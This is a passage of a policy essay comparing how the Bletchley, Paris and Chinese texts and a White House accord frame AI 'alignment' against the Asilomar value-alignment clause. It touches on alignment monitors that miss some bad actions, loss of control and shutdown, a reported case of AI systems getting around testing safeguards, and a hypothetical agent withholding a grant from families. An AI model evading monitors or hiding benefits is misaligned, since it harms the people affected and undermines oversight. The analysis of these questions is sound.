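The sentence covers "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones then, along with some specialised systems that could do similar harm. The governments at Bletchley therefore selected systems by capability, whereas the clause selects them by autonomy. A chatbot that knows a lot about biology but never acts without a prompt would worry the governments, but the clause probably doesn't cover it.

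The larger difference is between aligning AI with intent and aligning it with values. A model that helps a poisoner make poison is aligned with his intent, so the governments needed a separate category, misuse, for people with bad intentions. The clause needs no such category, because helping a poisoner is contrary to human values on almost any view. The two halves of the Bletchley sentence, on misuse and on alignment, therefore together cover much of what the clause covers.

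They don't cover all of it. In one version of the welfare case, ministers are pleased that the agent has stopped telling families about the school clothes grant, because it saves money. The agent is doing what the ministers want, and they aren't misusing it in any ordinary sense. One could answer that the agent frustrates the intentions of the legislators who created the grant. But then somebody has to decide whose intent counts, so "human intent" has the same gap as "human values".

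Intent may still have been easier to agree on than values. The governments at Bletchley disagree about many moral and political questions, but they could all want AI systems to do what their operators mean without settling those disagreements. This is a guess about their motives, but it fits Iason Gabriel's point that aligning AI with values requires somebody to choose the values.

One paragraph earlier, the same governments had listed the subjects that "need to be addressed" in AI generally: human rights, transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability, regulation, safety, human oversight, ethics, bias mitigation, and privacy and data protection. They left out alignment even though they knew the term, which they used a few lines later. Alignment seems to have come in with the subject of frontier models, while the list of desirable properties stayed much as it had been in 2019.

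The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration wanted developers to test and evaluate their models, and to be open about their plans to "measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities". They did not ask anyone to build aligned systems. A researcher quoted in CSER's *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* gave a reason to be cautious about asking for more, saying that safety guarantees are exceptionally hard to establish for systems that can take many kinds of action in open-ended settings, and that "key aspects of AI alignment remain under-defined". Yoshua Bengio had made a similar objection to the word "assured" in 2017.

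### Alignment as something to monitor

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls to monitor their models' "capabilities and alignment" during training and deployment, according to extracts in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. The monitoring is to focus on areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the controls must also stop models from hacking into systems.

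Here, as in the clause, alignment is a property of the model itself, and the companies have to monitor it during training and for as long as the model is in use. But the extracts don't specify what a model should be aligned with. A company could measure alignment against its own instructions to the model, its users' wishes or some account of human values, and these can give different results for the same behaviour. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't prescribe a single method of testing either.

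The companies specified who has to find the evidence convincing, which the clause leaves open. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The auditor, though, examines the monitoring. Suppose a model does a million tasks a day and acts on a wrong goal in one of every 10,000, and the company's monitor catches 90% of these cases. With these invented numbers, the monitor catches 90 bad actions a day and misses 10. An auditor could truthfully report that the controls are operating as the company intended, even though nobody could assure the public that the model's goals were right.

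Some commentary on the accord pays little attention to the word "alignment". Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* describes the companies' first promise as monitoring the "capabilities and behavior" of models. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) mentions monitoring in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats but not alignment. Replacing alignment with behaviour drops the Asilomar clause's demand that a system's goals also align with human values.

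The accord is voluntary and created no new law. The Cato Institute relays a suggestion that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could punish companies that break public promises. If that worked, a company might face penalties for failing to monitor alignment. That would be closer to a legal duty than anything California did with the clause. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in time.

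Six weeks later, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) again treated misalignment as a danger. Nine heads of state and government and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed it on 9 November. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including those from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". The developers also promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use.

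The clause requires only highly autonomous systems to be aligned. In Paris, high autonomy had itself become a source of risk, listed beside misalignment. The signatories didn't define misalignment, and elsewhere they used "align" in its everyday sense, as NIST does, writing of reporting arrangements that "align on incident classification". An evaluator who follows their framework may well end up testing a model's goals. But the commitment is to manage the risk that those goals are wrong, and a company can do that by limiting the model's access to other systems without changing its goals.

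The European Commission often describes the danger without using the term. In its short account of the EU's AI Act, which unlike these agreements is binding law, the Commission warns that the most advanced general-purpose models could "escape human control" and enable weapons attacks, cyberattacks and the distortion of people's beliefs. The Act itself may use words that this account omits, but the account shows that officials can explain the worry to the public by naming the outcome they fear, without discussing what a system is trying to do.

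### Value alignment on a Chinese list

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, has an appendix of fundamental principles for trustworthy AI. Jiang (2025) writes in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, an article in the state newspaper China Daily, that the appendix "mandates ultimate human control and value alignment". The five lists from the EU's expert group, the OECD, UNESCO, the White House and NIST have no such item.

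Sheehan and Singer (2025) explain in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the framework isn't a binding regulation, so "mandates" is too strong. TC260, which writes technical standards, and the national computer emergency response centre published it. Both are under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator. Many of China's leading AI specialists contributed, including people at universities, research labs, Alibaba and Huawei.

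Sheehan and Singer quote the principle at the top of the appendix, which calls for a control system so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". They don't discuss the value alignment item, and Jiang doesn't quote it. So neither account shows whether that item sets a standard for a system's goals, as the Asilomar clause does, or only for its output or developers. If it covers goals, China's list is the first of these official lists to include an equivalent of the clause.

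It could also mean keeping chatbots from criticising the government, which few people at Asilomar had in mind. Sheehan and Singer write that control over politically sensitive content has been the main purpose of China's binding AI rules so far. An official could impose such a restriction and call it aligning the chatbot with values. Neither account shows that the framework means this, but the clause wouldn't exclude it, because it doesn't say whose values count. Such a rule would be harder to reconcile with Principle 11, which refers to rights and freedoms.

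The framework is more likely than the other documents to lead to detailed requirements. Four months after the first version, TC260 issued a draft plan for the technical standards needed to implement it, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, are already in force. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. But labelling is easy to turn into a rule because an inspector can see whether a label is there, whereas a standard for value alignment would need a test that researchers have not yet agreed on.

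The table compares these documents with the clause.

| Text | Words used | Aligned with what? | Role of alignment | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar clause, 2017 | "align with human values" | Human values | Property to design in | Voluntary principle |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | "alignment with human intent" | Human intent | Source of risk | Political declaration |
| China's Framework 2.0, 2025 | "value alignment", in Jiang's paraphrase | Values of some kind | Principle for trustworthy AI | Non-binding guidance |
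| White House accord, 2026 | "capabilities and alignment" | Not specified | Property to monitor | Voluntary promise |
| Paris Declaration, 2026 | "model misalignment" | Not specified | Risk to manage | Diplomatic statement |

### Where did the wording come from?

Citations do little to settle whether official texts took alignment from Asilomar. The signatories in Paris listed the efforts they were building on, including the G7's Hiroshima process, the company commitments from the 2024 summit in Seoul, and a UN Security Council meeting on AI. They didn't list Asilomar, but they also left out Bletchley, which started the series of summits that Seoul continued, so Asilomar's absence can't show that they owed nothing to it. The governments at Bletchley named no earlier set of AI principles.

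Shared wording is better evidence. The OECD's commentary on its 2019 principles repeats the end of the clause almost exactly. The Bletchley phrase shares only "human" and a form of "align" with the clause, and has "intent" where the clause has "values". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a drafter working from the clause would have changed "values" to "intent" one time in ten, while a drafter working from the general language of AI research would have chosen "intent" half the time. Finding "intent" would then cut the odds that the clause was the source to a fifth of what they were.

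By 2023, an official who needed a phrase for the problem could also have found "intent" in several documents, though not in the Asilomar clause. NITRD's research plan used intent as the standard three months before the Asilomar conference. The paper on alignment that Gabriel quotes and the EU experts' draft also used it as the standard, both in 2018.

Framework 2.0 is a closer match, since "Value Alignment" and "Human Control" are both headings in the Asilomar list. Zeng and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had included that list in their 2018 comparison, so borrowing is possible. But "value alignment" was an ordinary technical term by then, and NITRD had used it before the conference. Jiang also quotes Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who has written a commentary on the framework. Hong thinks China is responding to "consensus concepts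 such as trustworthy AI", which suggests that the drafters were considering a broad international literature.

Officials explained their reasons by pointing to the technology. At Bletchley they wrote that nobody fully understood what frontier models could do, and that the pace of change and investment made the subject urgent. Framework 2.0's preface attributes the new version to breakthroughs "beyond expectation", such as models that reason much better than earlier ones. The Paris signatories also cited "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which the leaders of Finland and Norway had launched that September. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the call's signatories were worried because AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems. The White House meeting came after technology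 executives suggested that they should slow down or risk losing control, according to The Tribune.

The timing also suggests that the principles were not driving official interest in alignment. California endorsed the clause in 2018, but American and European officials left it out of their lists in the following years. Most of the official wording on alignment appeared only after powerful language models did.

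A defender of Asilomar's influence could fairly reply that even if governments took up alignment when they did because of the alarm, they had a word for the problem because of the earlier work. The strongest argument for this concerns the conference more than the clause. Scott Alexander thought the conference left everyone there, including people from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and Facebook, believing that everyone else took alignment seriously. Some of those companies now help governments write their declarations, or at least sign them. Elon Musk signed both the Asilomar principles in 2017 and the White House accord in 2026.

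If FLI helped make alignment a respectable subject inside the companies, it may have influenced official wording years later without being cited. But that influence would have depended on its grants and meetings, and hardly on the sentence that participants voted on. Stuart Russell had been making the argument about wrong objectives since at least 2014, and universities and a federal research plan were using the term before the vote. Even if fewer than 90% of participants had supported Principle 10, the governments at Bletchley would probably have written the same thing.

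### What FLI asks for now

FLI itself has put more weight on limits. Its 2023 open letter called for a pause in training the largest models. It was also among the organisations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), along with the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and many others. A campaign site, *Pro Human Declaration*, links to a copy on FLI's website.

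This declaration does borrow from Asilomar. Its first item, as given in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, includes the sentence "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems." The same words open Asilomar's Principle 16, on human control. A text that draws directly on the Asilomar list can therefore resemble it unmistakably, and neither the Bletchley phrase nor the Paris one is nearly as similar.

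Phrases from the value alignment clause also appear in the declaration, but for different purposes. "Highly autonomous AI systems" now need review before development and independent oversight if it isn't obvious that people can control them. The preamble says "those who wield technological power" should be accountable to "human values", so that standard applies to people and companies. None of the seven items in the declaration's first part, on keeping humans in charge, requires a system's goals to align with anything. The sentence borrowed from Principle 16 also omits the ending, which says that people delegate decisions to accomplish objectives they have chosen.

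The demands are also much stricter than in 2017. Asilomar's Principle 22 called for strict safety and control measures on systems designed to improve or copy themselves. The new declaration would ban the design of AI systems that can autonomously improve or copy themselves, or that can resist being shut down. It would also prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably.

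One can read that prohibition as spelling out what the clause implies. If developers should build highly autonomous systems so that their alignment "can be assured", it seems to follow that they shouldn't build systems whose alignment nobody can assure. The clause never draws this conclusion, and it doesn't say whom the developers must convince. The declaration names scientists and the public, but they must be convinced that superintelligence would be safe and controllable, which is not the same as its having good goals.

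FLI's allies have changed along with its demands. Company executives supported the Asilomar principles, and Kevin Kiley used Musk's signature to recommend them to California's legislators. The *Pro Human Declaration* campaign asks people to sign so that AI serves all of humanity, "not just Musk and Altman". A coalition of unions, churches and parents' groups that distrusts the companies has an obvious reason to ask governments for prohibitions rather than ask the companies for assurances about their systems' values.

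The welfare agent would satisfy all seven items on keeping humans in charge, but the families would still lose the grant until somebody noticed. An organisation worried most about permanently losing control of AI may find that gap acceptable, because people who keep control of a system can correct its goals later.
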